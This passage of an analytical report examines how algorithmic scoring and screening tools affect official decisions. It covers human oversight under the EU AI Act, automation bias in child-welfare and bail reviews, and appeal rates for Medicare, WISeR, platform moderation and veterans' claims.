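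An agency can test whether a score changes its decisions as a whole. Irene's could hide the score from officials in a random sample of claims and compare refusal rates. Suppose officials refuse 30 per cent of claims with mismatched earnings when they see a high score, and 28 per cent of similar claims when the score is hidden. The mismatch is then causing nearly all of the refusals, and the agency should repair its payroll records before it spends money on the model. If hiding the score cuts refusals to 10 per cent, the score is causing two-thirds of them, and an audit of the model is urgent.

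## Whether human review catches errors, and the work it adds

Hiding a score from some officials but not others would show how much it affects their decisions, but not whether they notice when it is wrong. Many legal protections depend on reviewers noticing these errors.

### What the law asks of the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk tools to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the tool's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it in any given case, and stop the system. The supplier must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias.

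Article 26 of the EU act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires the organisation using the tool to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a tool counts as high-risk, so having a human in the process does not exempt the tool from these rules. The act therefore avoids the loophole for token review that critics see in the UK's rules.

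Both articles describe the reviewer's position but contain little about results. They don't set a minimum time per case or the share of errors a reviewer should catch. A claimant could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to read the file, but an agency could answer that the act leaves it free to organise its own staff.

The strictest rule covers tools that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the double check would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Because of this exemption, a similar rule in Detroit might not have helped the man whom police arrested after a false match.

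Public bodies also have a long time to comply. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, a tool already in use when those duties begin is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The regulation also weakened a separate training duty on organisations, from ensuring that staff understand AI well enough to taking measures to support their learning. The Commission must still issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, which could make "support" more specific.

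The UK's test of meaningful human involvement also applies to law enforcement, under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) as amended in 2025. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply the test inconsistently, which fits what the regulator found among employers using recruitment tools.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises part of the EU's human oversight duty as overriding decisions "when necessary". Testing whether reviewers do this requires cases in which the tool is known to have been wrong.

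### A fault in Allegheny County's scores

A programming fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced such cases. From August 2016, workers on the county's child-welfare hotline saw a score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a report. The tool used official records to predict whether a child would be removed from home or become the subject of another report. If the removal score reached 18, the tool labelled the investigation "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close the report.

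For some families, the live database wrongly returned zeros, so the tool missed parts of their history and usually scored them too low. Researchers later recalculated the scores from the correct data. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the corrected scores with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

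Workers investigated 66 per cent of the reports that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. The 66 per cent includes the mistaken labels, so the rate for correct labels must have been higher.

Workers did much better with scores that were too low. Among families shown a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30 per cent of the rest. This seems to have been good judgement, because social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range. Families who should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the worker saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

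Except at the top of the scale, workers showed no such clear pattern with scores that were too high, which is the kind of error that hurt Irene. One possible reason is that a hotline worker has more to fear from missing a child in danger than from ordering an unnecessary visit.

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that other people had miscalculated. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. Reviewers may catch the errors they already worry about, which may not be the ones that harm the person under review.

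The Allegheny results do not prove that workers recognised the faulty scores. A worker who never looked at the score would also have investigated families whose scores were too low more often, because their real history was in the county's records. But workers clearly did look at the scores, because after the tool arrived they investigated 71 per cent of families with a corrected removal score of 18 or more, up from 58 per cent, while the share for all reports stayed at around 45 per cent. Most likely, they combined the score with their own reading of the case, and that reading limited the damage when the score was wrong.

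They were well placed to do so because they could open the same records that the tool summarised, and those records were correct. Many had also learned to make the decision without a score. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) write in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that workers entered the details of the report before the score appeared, and that handling a call took 25 to 35 minutes on average, including the write-up. In contrast, Irene's official had 90 seconds and incorrect records.

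De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether workers who had never done the job without a score would cope as well. Cheng and Chouldechova compared senior workers, who had each handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool arrived, with newer ones. The newer workers' decisions followed the score more closely. Senior workers investigated more often, even for similar reports with the same score, but Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that they compensated better for the fault. This is encouraging, but the newer workers had experienced colleagues around them, so the study cannot show what happens once everyone who worked without the tool has left.

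### Why the override rate says so little

An agency may count how often its reviewers override the tool to show that they are independent. A study of bail judges by Angelova and colleagues (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) shows why that count can mislead. The judges departed from the tool in 18 per cent of cases, rejecting 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain. In every 100 cases, about ten decisions were harsher than the tool recommended and nine were more lenient.

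These judges did override the tool, but nine in ten did worse than it when they did. The skilled minority overrode it about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. An agency could not have told the two groups apart by their override rates.

The stronger and weaker judges differed in how they used facts that the tool left out. After one defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain other defendants whom the tool rated low-risk, but this did not detectably change pretrial misconduct. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address.

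The judges had little information. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and typically asked the defendant nothing. The officers who prepared the reports could recommend departing from the tool's recommendation if a supervisor approved. They did so in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. The officers' review therefore hardly ever helped a defendant whom the tool had rated too harshly.

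Angelova and colleagues cite similar results from other fields. Managers who often overrode a hiring tool made worse hires. When doctors treating an irregular heartbeat departed from the guidelines, they usually had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when an exception makes sense.

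The bail and Allegheny studies tested reviewers on different problems, which may explain their different results. In Allegheny, the tool relied on wrong facts, and workers could see the right ones. In the bail study, the tool's facts were generally right, and most judges tried and failed to predict better than it did. Two studies are weak evidence for a general rule, but they suggest that agencies should expect more from reviewers who check facts than from those who second-guess a forecast.

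### Why officials go along with a wrong score

Automation bias takes two forms. An official makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when Irene's official refused her claim. An official makes an error of omission by missing a problem because the tool didn't flag it. Human review of flagged cases can correct only errors of commission, because nobody looks at the unflagged cases.

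According to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, complex tasks and time pressure make people rely on tools too much. People may also rely on them too little. Someone who has watched a program make mistakes may reject its advice even when the program is more accurate than they are, a tendency called algorithm aversion.

Most studies of automation bias have looked at tasks with an answer that someone could in principle find out, such as diagnosing an illness or noticing a cockpit fault, while most studies of algorithm aversion have looked at forecasts. Deciding whether a claimant has undeclared income is closer to a diagnosis, which is another reason not to expect benefit officials to override a tool as readily as judges do.

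Telling people to watch for errors may not be enough if they can't recognise one. Cheng and Chouldechova describe an online experiment by Green and Chen in which participants used a risk tool to make predictions about defendants. Their predictions were less accurate than the tool's, and they could not reliably judge how accurate their own predictions or the tool's were. The participants were members of the public, who lacked a judge's training and context.

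Judges may also follow a tool, whether or not it is right, because they can share the blame for a mistake with it. Stevenson and Doleac raised this possibility about Virginia. It also fits the results of Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, who compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive algorithmic recommendations. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent.

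Some experiments have found that holding people accountable reduces automation bias, but real accountability can make people follow a tool more often without helping them use it better. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

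Office rules can also encourage workers to agree with the tool. In Allegheny County, a worker who agreed with a mandatory label could order the investigation, while one who disagreed had to persuade a supervisor. Other offices might require written reasons only for an override. That rule discourages careless departures from a good tool, but it also makes agreeing quicker than overriding.

Suppose Irene's official has 450 minutes to review 300 recommendations, 30 of which are wrong, and that writing the reasons for each override takes ten minutes. An official who overrides nothing has 90 seconds to read each file. One who catches all 30 errors spends 300 minutes writing, which leaves 30 seconds per file. Nobody could find 30 errors at that speed, so the official will either miss most of them or fall behind.

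The agency could instead spend the same 300 minutes on written reasons for a random tenth of all decisions, whether or not the official followed the tool. Officials would then save no time by agreeing with it. But the agency would lose most of the written reasons for overrides, which can help it find faults in the tool. Citron's proposal would add work to agreeing rather than overriding, because it asks hearing officers to justify relying on the computer.

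An agency can also test its reviewers directly, for example by putting 40 invented files with known errors into the normal queue and counting how many the officials catch. If they catch 12, the true catch rate is probably between about 18 and 45 per cent. This test would be much more informative than the override rate, and the agency could repeat it after giving officials more time or changing the rule on reasons.

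Public complaints may not push an agency to run such a test, because human oversight can reassure people, although it did not make the bank look fairer in the loan experiment. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found that 223 people shown a scenario about illegal holiday lets thought a human working with an algorithm was more capable and better intentioned than an algorithm alone.

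### Why most flags can be false

Even a fairly accurate tool can send reviewers mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose an agency runs 10,000 claims through a fraud-detection program, and 100 of them (1 per cent) are fraudulent. The program has a sensitivity of 80 per cent, meaning it flags 80 of those 100. It also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the 9,900 honest claims, or 990.

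The agency now has 1,070 flags, and about 93 per cent of them are false. If an official spends 30 minutes on each, roughly what an Allegheny worker spends on a call and its report, the review takes 535 hours, or nearly seven hours for each real case of fraud among them. This is far less than the 5,000 hours needed to read all 10,000 files, but it adds work if the agency previously checked only a few hundred.

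Lowering the false-alarm rate reduces the share of false flags far more than catching the last 20 frauds does. A program that caught all 100 frauds but still flagged 10 per cent of honest claims would produce 1,090 flags, about 91 per cent of them false. The table keeps sensitivity at 80 per cent and changes only the false-alarm rate.

| Honest claims wrongly flagged | False flags | All flags | Share of flags that are false | Staff hours at 30 minutes each |
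|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 990 | 1,070 | 93% | 535 |
| 5% | 495 | 575 | 86% | 288 |
| 1% | 99 | 179 | 55% | 90 |

An agency usually can't move down this table just by raising its threshold, because it would also miss more fraud. It needs a better model, better data or a narrower group of claims to search.

The quality of the review matters a great deal at these rates. If officials cleared 90 per cent of the false alarms, which would be an excellent record for people who see them all day, they would still refuse 99 honest claimants and catch at most 80 frauds. If the agency can spare only 100 hours for review, each flag gets less than six minutes, and officials will probably refuse more honest people.

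False alarms also take attention away from other people when the number of staff is fixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think Allegheny's overall investigation rate stayed the same because the county was already investigating as many reports as it could. Under that limit, an unnecessary visit to one family may prevent a visit to another.

### A tool that staff had to correct

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Employment and Support Allowance to people whose illness or disability limits their ability to work. Applicants describe their condition in their own words, and an official matches it to the department's list of recognised conditions. In July 2020, the department introduced a program that suggested a match by comparing spellings. DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*, an official record from February 2025, reports that the program matched only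 35 per cent of conditions correctly. Staff had to correct the other 65 per cent by hand.

Some of the errors were serious. The program classified chronic fatigue as chronic renal failure, and a partly amputated foot as partial sight. The department's software registered each claim with the suggested condition before an official reviewed it, so a mistake stayed on the record unless someone noticed it.

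Big Brother Watch's *Unreliable AI usage by DWP* (2025) argues that thousands of people could have wrongly lost their claims without a "human backstop". The campaign group describes the program as determining eligibility, but according to the department's record, it only matched conditions and officials decided the claims. The group's central point still holds, because the department relied on staff to catch the program's errors.

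In 2024, the department replaced the program with a small language model that matches conditions by meaning. The model was right for 87 per cent of 360 sample conditions, and the department now reports a monthly average of 91.4 per cent. According to the record, the tool has saved 42,500 staff hours over more than 780,000 cases since 2020, or a little over three minutes per case. That figure covers both versions, so it does not show whether the first one saved any time once staff corrections are counted.

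Officials may also check a more accurate tool less carefully, since people tend to rely more on a tool they have seen do well. Suppose that when 65 of every 100 matches were wrong, officials knew they had to read everything and caught 95 per cent of the errors. About three errors per 100 matches would get through. If they now catch only 60 per cent of the roughly nine errors per 100, between three and four would get through. Staff would have far less to correct, but claimants would be no better off.

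The department lists the risk that human review "is not meaningful". According to its record, staff receive training and an on-screen reminder to check the match. The department had also planned to have staff verify a sample of live matches, but this had not been done because the operations team seemed content with the tool's accuracy. The record does not show how the department calculates the 91.4 per cent. If the figure counts the suggestions that officials leave unchanged, careless reviewers would make the tool look more accurate.

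### When software allocates the work

Software that assigns cases can also slow staff down. Peru's environmental enforcement agency has nine months from bringing charges against a company to finish the case, or twelve with an extension. If it misses the deadline, it must close the case. Managers used to assign cases, often unevenly. In 2023, the agency tried an algorithm that balanced workloads and gave priority to cases close to their deadline. It scored cases and staff capacity, not members of the public.

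*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 95 legal analysts and 1,405 cases. Managers assigned cases to some analysts, and an algorithm assigned them to the others. Analysts who got their cases from managers finished about 40 per cent of them on time. The rate was 5 percentage points lower for analysts who got theirs from the algorithm, and the gap widened as the backlog grew.

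Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, but the algorithm did not match cases to analysts this way. It had data on deadlines and complexity, but not on who wrote well or knew the law for a particular industry. This knowledge was especially valuable in 2023, because the agency had just hired dozens of temporary analysts. An agency with a settled team might lose less from using the algorithm.

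The trial also tested a milder change. For randomly chosen cases, the software suggested completion dates that analysts could ignore. These dates raised on-time completion by about 4 points, mainly when managers had assigned the cases. Neither change affected fines, how often companies appealed or how those appeals ended, so there was no sign that analysts had traded quality for speed.

A benefit office could face the same choice when it assigns flagged claims to reviewers. A file with two conflicting payroll entries may need someone who knows how employers file corrections, although giving each reviewer an equal number of claims would look fair. Irene's claim would have had a better chance with such a reviewer, even one with a longer queue.

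## Who appeals, and how often appeals succeed

When an official and a reviewer both miss an error, as they did in Irene's case, the person it harms is usually the only one left to challenge it. Some of the best figures on how often people appeal come from Medicare Advantage. These private plans cover many of the Americans who qualify for Medicare, the public health insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled. Before an expensive treatment such as chemotherapy, the patient's doctor normally has to ask the insurer for approval, a step called prior authorisation.

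In 2024 these insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 per cent of the total, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals. The appeals went back to the insurer, which fully or partly reversed its decision in 80.7 per cent of them:

4.1 million × 0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 380,000 reversals

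That is about 9 per cent of all refusals. Roughly 90,000 more stood because the appeal failed, and 3.6 million stood because nobody appealed.

These data do not separate refusals in which AI played a part from the rest. Insurers and their critics don't agree on what an AI-assisted refusal would be. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, UnitedHealth's finance chief says that AI does not decide whether to approve or deny care. Stacie Sutter, an executive at a company that handles billing for hospitals, agrees that this is technically true, but says software approves the easy requests and sends the others to a clinician, so it selects the requests that someone might refuse. Sutter, whose company's clients earn more when insurers approve care, wants insurers to publish separate denial and reversal rates for requests with and without AI screening. Without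 such figures, nobody can tell whether AI-assisted refusals are worse than others.

### Why 80.7 per cent is not an error rate

Patients with strong medical evidence are probably more likely to appeal, so the 80.7 per cent does not mean that insurers get four refusals in five wrong. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the insurer misjudged the request. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor needed to supply.

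The totals do set limits on the error rate. If the insurers decided every appeal correctly, the 380,000 refusals they reversed were wrong, the 90,000 they upheld were correct, and the only unknown is how many of the 3.6 million unappealed refusals were wrong.

| Unappealed refusals that were wrong (assumed) | All wrong refusals | Share of all refusals that were wrong | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
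| None | 0.4 million | 9% | 100% |
| 10% | 0.7 million | 18% | 51% |
| 40% | 1.8 million | 45% | 21% |
| 80.7%, as among appeals | 3.3 million | 81% | 11.5% |
| All | 4.0 million | 98% | 9.5% |

Every row fits the published figures. Appeals may have corrected all of the wrong refusals or fewer than one in ten.

If the people who appeal have unusually strong cases, success rates should fall as more people appeal. The 2022 figures for traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, roughly fit this pattern. People appealed 19.6 per cent of refusals of non-emergency ambulance transport and won 26.3 per cent of those appeals. They appealed only 1.5 per cent of refusals of medical equipment and won 63.9 per cent of those appeals. The services are so different that this may be a coincidence.

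In Medicare Advantage, the share of refusals that were appealed rose from 7.5 per cent in 2019 to 11.5 per cent in 2024, yet insurers still reversed more than 80 per cent of those appealed. The additional appeals cannot have been much weaker than the earlier ones, unless the refusals had become less justified. Kaiser had the lowest appeal rate (1.6 per cent) and the lowest reversal rate (51 per cent). It mostly runs its own hospitals, so its doctors may settle the clearest disputes before anyone appeals.

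A random sample gives a better idea of which row is realistic. In a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) had reviewers examine 250 prior authorisation denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in June 2019. They found that 13 per cent met Medicare's coverage rules, much nearer the top of the table than the bottom. If the rate had stayed the same, there would still have been more than 500,000 wrong refusals in 2024. The reviewers judged the insurers' case files, but a patient can win an appeal with a new document even if the refusal was correct on the original file. Dividing the 9 per cent by the 13 therefore doesn't show that appeals correct most errors.

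### Nursing care and the nH Predict lawsuit

After a hospital stay, some patients need a few weeks in a skilled nursing facility. In June 2024, 19 Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12 per cent of requests for admission, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 per cent of these refusals. The insurers reversed 95 per cent of the refusals that were appealed, or about 17 per cent of all refusals. HHS OIG concluded that insurers had at first refused some patients care they needed.

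The contractor naviHealth, which belongs to UnitedHealth, processed half of the requests and refused 14 per cent of them. On appeal, insurers reversed 97 per cent of its refusals. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 per cent of its own, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. An insurer that reverses almost every refusal people appeal should be asking why it refused. If people appealed the other refusals about as often, insurers must have reversed about 92 per cent of those on appeal too.

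NaviHealth also built nH Predict, a program that estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with about six million others. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a November 2023 lawsuit alleging that UnitedHealth used the program to deny care. UnitedHealthcare told the Minnesota Star Tribune (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025) that medical directors make its coverage decisions and that the program only helps staff and families plan care.

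The "90% error rate" that social media posts about the case often attribute to nH Predict is an alleged rate of reversal on appeal. The figure comes from the complaint, as the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. If both figures were right, appeals would have reversed about 18 of every 10,000 denials, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,982 were wrong. The alleged appeal rate is far below the 18 per cent that HHS OIG found, perhaps because the lawsuit concerns decisions to end a stay early, while HHS OIG counted refusals to admit patients.

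Insurers reversed appealed denials more often for nursing facilities than for long-term hospitals, and the type of care explains this gap better than nH Predict does. The 19 insurers reversed only 36 per cent of appealed long-term hospital denials, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. UnitedHealth says that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for those hospitals, which might suggest that the tool is to blame for the higher rate at nursing facilities. But long-term hospitals treat different patients, and insurers reversed nearly all appealed nursing-facility denials even when naviHealth was not involved.

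The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let two continue, because UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make those decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) then required the company to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, though not the source code. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth, a contractor, and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a reason to investigate, but because the company introduced both together, it does not show whether either one caused it.

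The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may slip because the District Court extended a deadline for expert evidence in September and asked both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines. In a parallel case against the insurer Humana, a federal court's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) dismissed some claims and allowed others to proceed.

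### The first year of WISeR

Traditional Medicare used to require prior authorisation for only a few services. In January 2026 the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), started a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). It covers 13 services in six states, including epidural injections for back pain. Six private companies use AI to assess the requests, and a clinician has to review every refusal. CMS chose services it considers prone to fraud or misuse. Medicare's spending on one of them, skin substitutes, had risen by nearly 700 per cent in two years, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*.

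The digital rights group EFF sued for records of the pilot. The records show that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved.

CMS pays the companies for refusing requests that do not meet Medicare's criteria, unless someone gets the refusal overturned by appealing or resubmitting. A company therefore has much less reason to avoid wrong refusals that people will accept than refusals they will fight. If patients appealed and won as often as in Medicare Advantage, a company would lose its payment for about nine in every hundred refusals, however many were wrong. CMS also reduces payments for slow or inaccurate decisions, but EFF found that low quality scores cut them by only 5 to 10 per cent.

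In Texas, the company approved about 62 per cent of requests at first and 84 per cent after physicians reviewed the rest, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore approved 58 per cent of the requests that failed the first check (22 of every 38). That is more than six times the share of refusals that appeals reverse in Medicare Advantage. The comparison is loose, because the first check was not a final decision. But if the review was automatic, as the rule on clinicians implies, patients benefited from it without doing anything.

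Some patients may stop seeking treatment without being refused, which leaves them no decision to appeal. Bill Curry, who raises cattle in rural Oklahoma, drives two and a half hours each way for an epidural every few months. This year he had to make the trip twice before he got the injection, CBS News reports, and he has not gone back for a third visit that his clinic wanted for paperwork.

HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study that compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the pilot's first six months, epidural injections fell by 15.0 per cent and the other targeted services by 19.5 per cent. The researchers could not tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary.

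Patients who win an appeal also don't get back the time they spent waiting. The companies are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but EFF found a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. The Office of Sen. Cantwell cites a survey by Washington State's hospital association in which approvals that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight. Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* that appeals there can take further weeks.

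Within three months, CMS had asked at least four of the six companies in the pilot to explain failures or submit plans to correct them, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. In the summer, Senate Republicans defeated an attempt to end the programme, and CMS plans to add more services. In June, the Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene (2026) wrote to CMS asking for each state's refusal and appeal rates. With those rates, the Medicare Advantage calculation could be repeated for WISeR.

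### Social media, copyright claims and credit reports

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people complain to a platform that has removed their content, suspended their account or ignored their report of someone else's post. Over two years, users appealed 165 million decisions to platforms, which reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Reversal rates vary widely by platform. The blogger Maynard calculates 9.6 per cent for YouTube and 93.5 per cent for the clothing retailer SHEIN. Restoring product listings is a different task from judging hate speech in videos, so these rates are a poor guide to which company makes more mistakes.

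Users can also go to an independent dispute body. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, made about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It examined the disputed content in only 2,907 cases, and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of them, or 59 per cent. In the other 7,378 cases the platform did not send the content, so the centre found for the user by default. As a share of all decisions, the reversal rate is 88 per cent if these defaults count as reversals and 17 per cent if they do not.

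Most of the users who won by default were trying to get a suspended account back, and many wrote to the centre in frustration. The centre saw the content in fewer than 150 suspension cases, and it sided with the user in only 35 per cent of them. Its decisions don't bind the platforms, and platforms don't consistently report whether they comply.

Another dispute body, User Rights, does track what happens after its decisions. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of concluded cases. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in how the system looks, but their figures on results are unflattering. People who complained about TikTok got what they wanted 69 per cent of the time. For Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, the share was below 7 per cent, so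 most users who win against Meta do not get what they wanted.

The campaign group HateAid tested the platforms by reporting content it considered illegal and following the cases. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026) reports that 24 per cent of internal complaints about a refusal to act succeeded in 2024, but only 7.2 per cent did in 2025. A weakness of the test is that HateAid decided for itself what was illegal, but the results depend less on which users happen to complain.

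YouTube's copyright system, Content ID, compares uploaded videos with copyright owners' files and makes claims automatically, often sending a video's advertising revenue to the copyright owner. In the first half of 2021 it made more than 720 million claims, according to YouTube's first copyright transparency report. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1 per cent of the claims and won 60 per cent of the disputes. Many of the undisputed claims were probably correct, and others may have cost the uploader too little to be worth disputing.

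| Decisions | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all adverse decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Medicare Advantage nursing-facility admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% |
| YouTube copyright claims, early 2021 | Under 1% | 60% | Under 0.6% |

The last column is a better guide than the reversal rate to how much difference appeals make, though it isn't the correction rate. Appeals reverse about twice as large a share of nursing-facility refusals as of Medicare Advantage refusals in general, although the two reversal rates look fairly similar.

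In a US Federal Trade Commission study published in 2012, 1,001 consumers checked their credit reports with a researcher's help, whether or not they had ever complained. About 26 per cent found an error that might matter. After they disputed the errors, 21 per cent of all participants had a report changed, and 13 per cent had their credit score change. About four in five of those who filed disputes won some change, close to the success rate in Medicare Advantage.

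### Errors in veterans' claims

Appeals are sometimes the main evidence that a tool is failing, and the selection effect makes that evidence hard to interpret. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) must help veterans gather the medical evidence for disability claims. In December 2021 it introduced Automated Decision Support, which collects records, searches them for keywords, writes a summary and orders a medical examination if the evidence seems insufficient. An official then decides the claim.

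The VA recorded about 66,000 errors in gathering evidence in fiscal year 2021 and more than 329,000 in fiscal 2026, according to an investigation by The Beam, an Arizona State University newsroom, published by KSL. Officials reviewing appealed decisions sent back 23 per cent of them in 2021 and 35 per cent in 2026.

The VA says no evidence shows that the tool causes errors. It attributes the rise to a fourfold increase since 2020 in the number of denials that veterans took to this kind of review, and it counts these errors only when someone appeals. That would explain most of the rise, since four times 66,000 is 264,000, compared with the actual 329,000. But more reviews would not by themselves raise the share that reviewers send back, and the VA did not respond when The Beam pointed this out.

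The rising share doesn't prove that the tool is to blame. Veterans with stronger cases may have become more likely to ask for a review, perhaps because more of them had lawyers. The VA's statistics also don't distinguish a program's mistakes from a person's, and the tool handles only certain conditions.

Some direct evidence shows that the tool makes mistakes. Staff at three regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that it often missed details. In a 2025 case, an appeals judge found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and the service records of a veteran whose asthma claim the VA had refused without an examination. This evidence does not show that the tool makes more mistakes than the staff who used to gather the records by hand.

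The VA's best counter-evidence is a sample of claims in which officials had decided close to 94 per cent of the individual conditions correctly. The sample does not depend on who appeals, but it mixes approvals with refusals, so the overall figure could hide a much worse record on refusals. The VA could settle much of the argument by sampling only refusals and comparing conditions the tool handles with those it doesn't, before and after the tool was introduced. This would be worth doing soon, because the VA wants to use the tool on 90 per cent of claims by the end of 2027.

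### What stops people from appealing

Medicare patients often have a doctor's office that can write the appeal, yet nearly nine in ten refusals go unchallenged. People who apply for public housing may have no one to help them appeal. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024) draws on interviews about housing assistance in two cities near Boston and about land claims near Chennai, India. Neither the housing nor the land decisions used algorithms, so the difficulties of appealing come from the process itself.

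Near Boston, applicants generally had ten days to respond to a letter from the housing authority. Some did not speak English well, had cognitive impairments or were too overwhelmed by losing their home to deal with the post. When the authority denied priority status to one woman, an immigrant from El Salvador, she did not want to appeal because she felt it would "stir up trouble". Her housing case manager guided her through the appeal, and she won. In an interview, she said she still did not understand why the authority had turned her down, and that she would not appeal again.

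Her case shows why people who don't appeal may have claims as good as those of people who do. She would probably have dropped a winning case if she had been on her own. She needed someone she trusted to tell her that appealing was safe and then help her do it. A fuller explanation would not have helped much, since her case manager could already explain what was happening.

In the villages near Chennai, applying for a land deed meant losing a day's pay, travelling to a distant office and paying for photocopies. Officials sometimes claimed they had never received the application. People also feared retaliation. Residents of one village said a local leader had moved them down the list for housing because they had not supported him in an election. People were still willing to press their claims, especially as a group. Staff from a local charity went with them to meetings, and several families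 would sign one letter.

The study covered a few dozen people whom the researchers mostly found through charities, lawyers and case managers, so it can't show how many others give up or which obstacle matters most. It probably also missed the most isolated people.

### Help, automatic review and software

Comparing the success rates of people with and without a lawyer or adviser is a misleading way to judge whether help matters, because advisers may choose the strongest cases. Greiner and Pattanayak avoided this problem in a randomised trial published in 2012. A student legal clinic at Harvard offered to represent a random selection of people in appeals over unemployment benefits. Those who received an offer won 76 per cent of the time and the others 72 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The offer also delayed the decisions.

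Many people in the comparison group found a lawyer elsewhere, which would have hidden some of the benefit. More importantly, everyone in the trial already had an appeal and had contacted the clinic. The woman in the housing study would never have got that far. The trial is therefore weak evidence about persuading people with good cases to appeal at all, which might be the kind of help that matters most.

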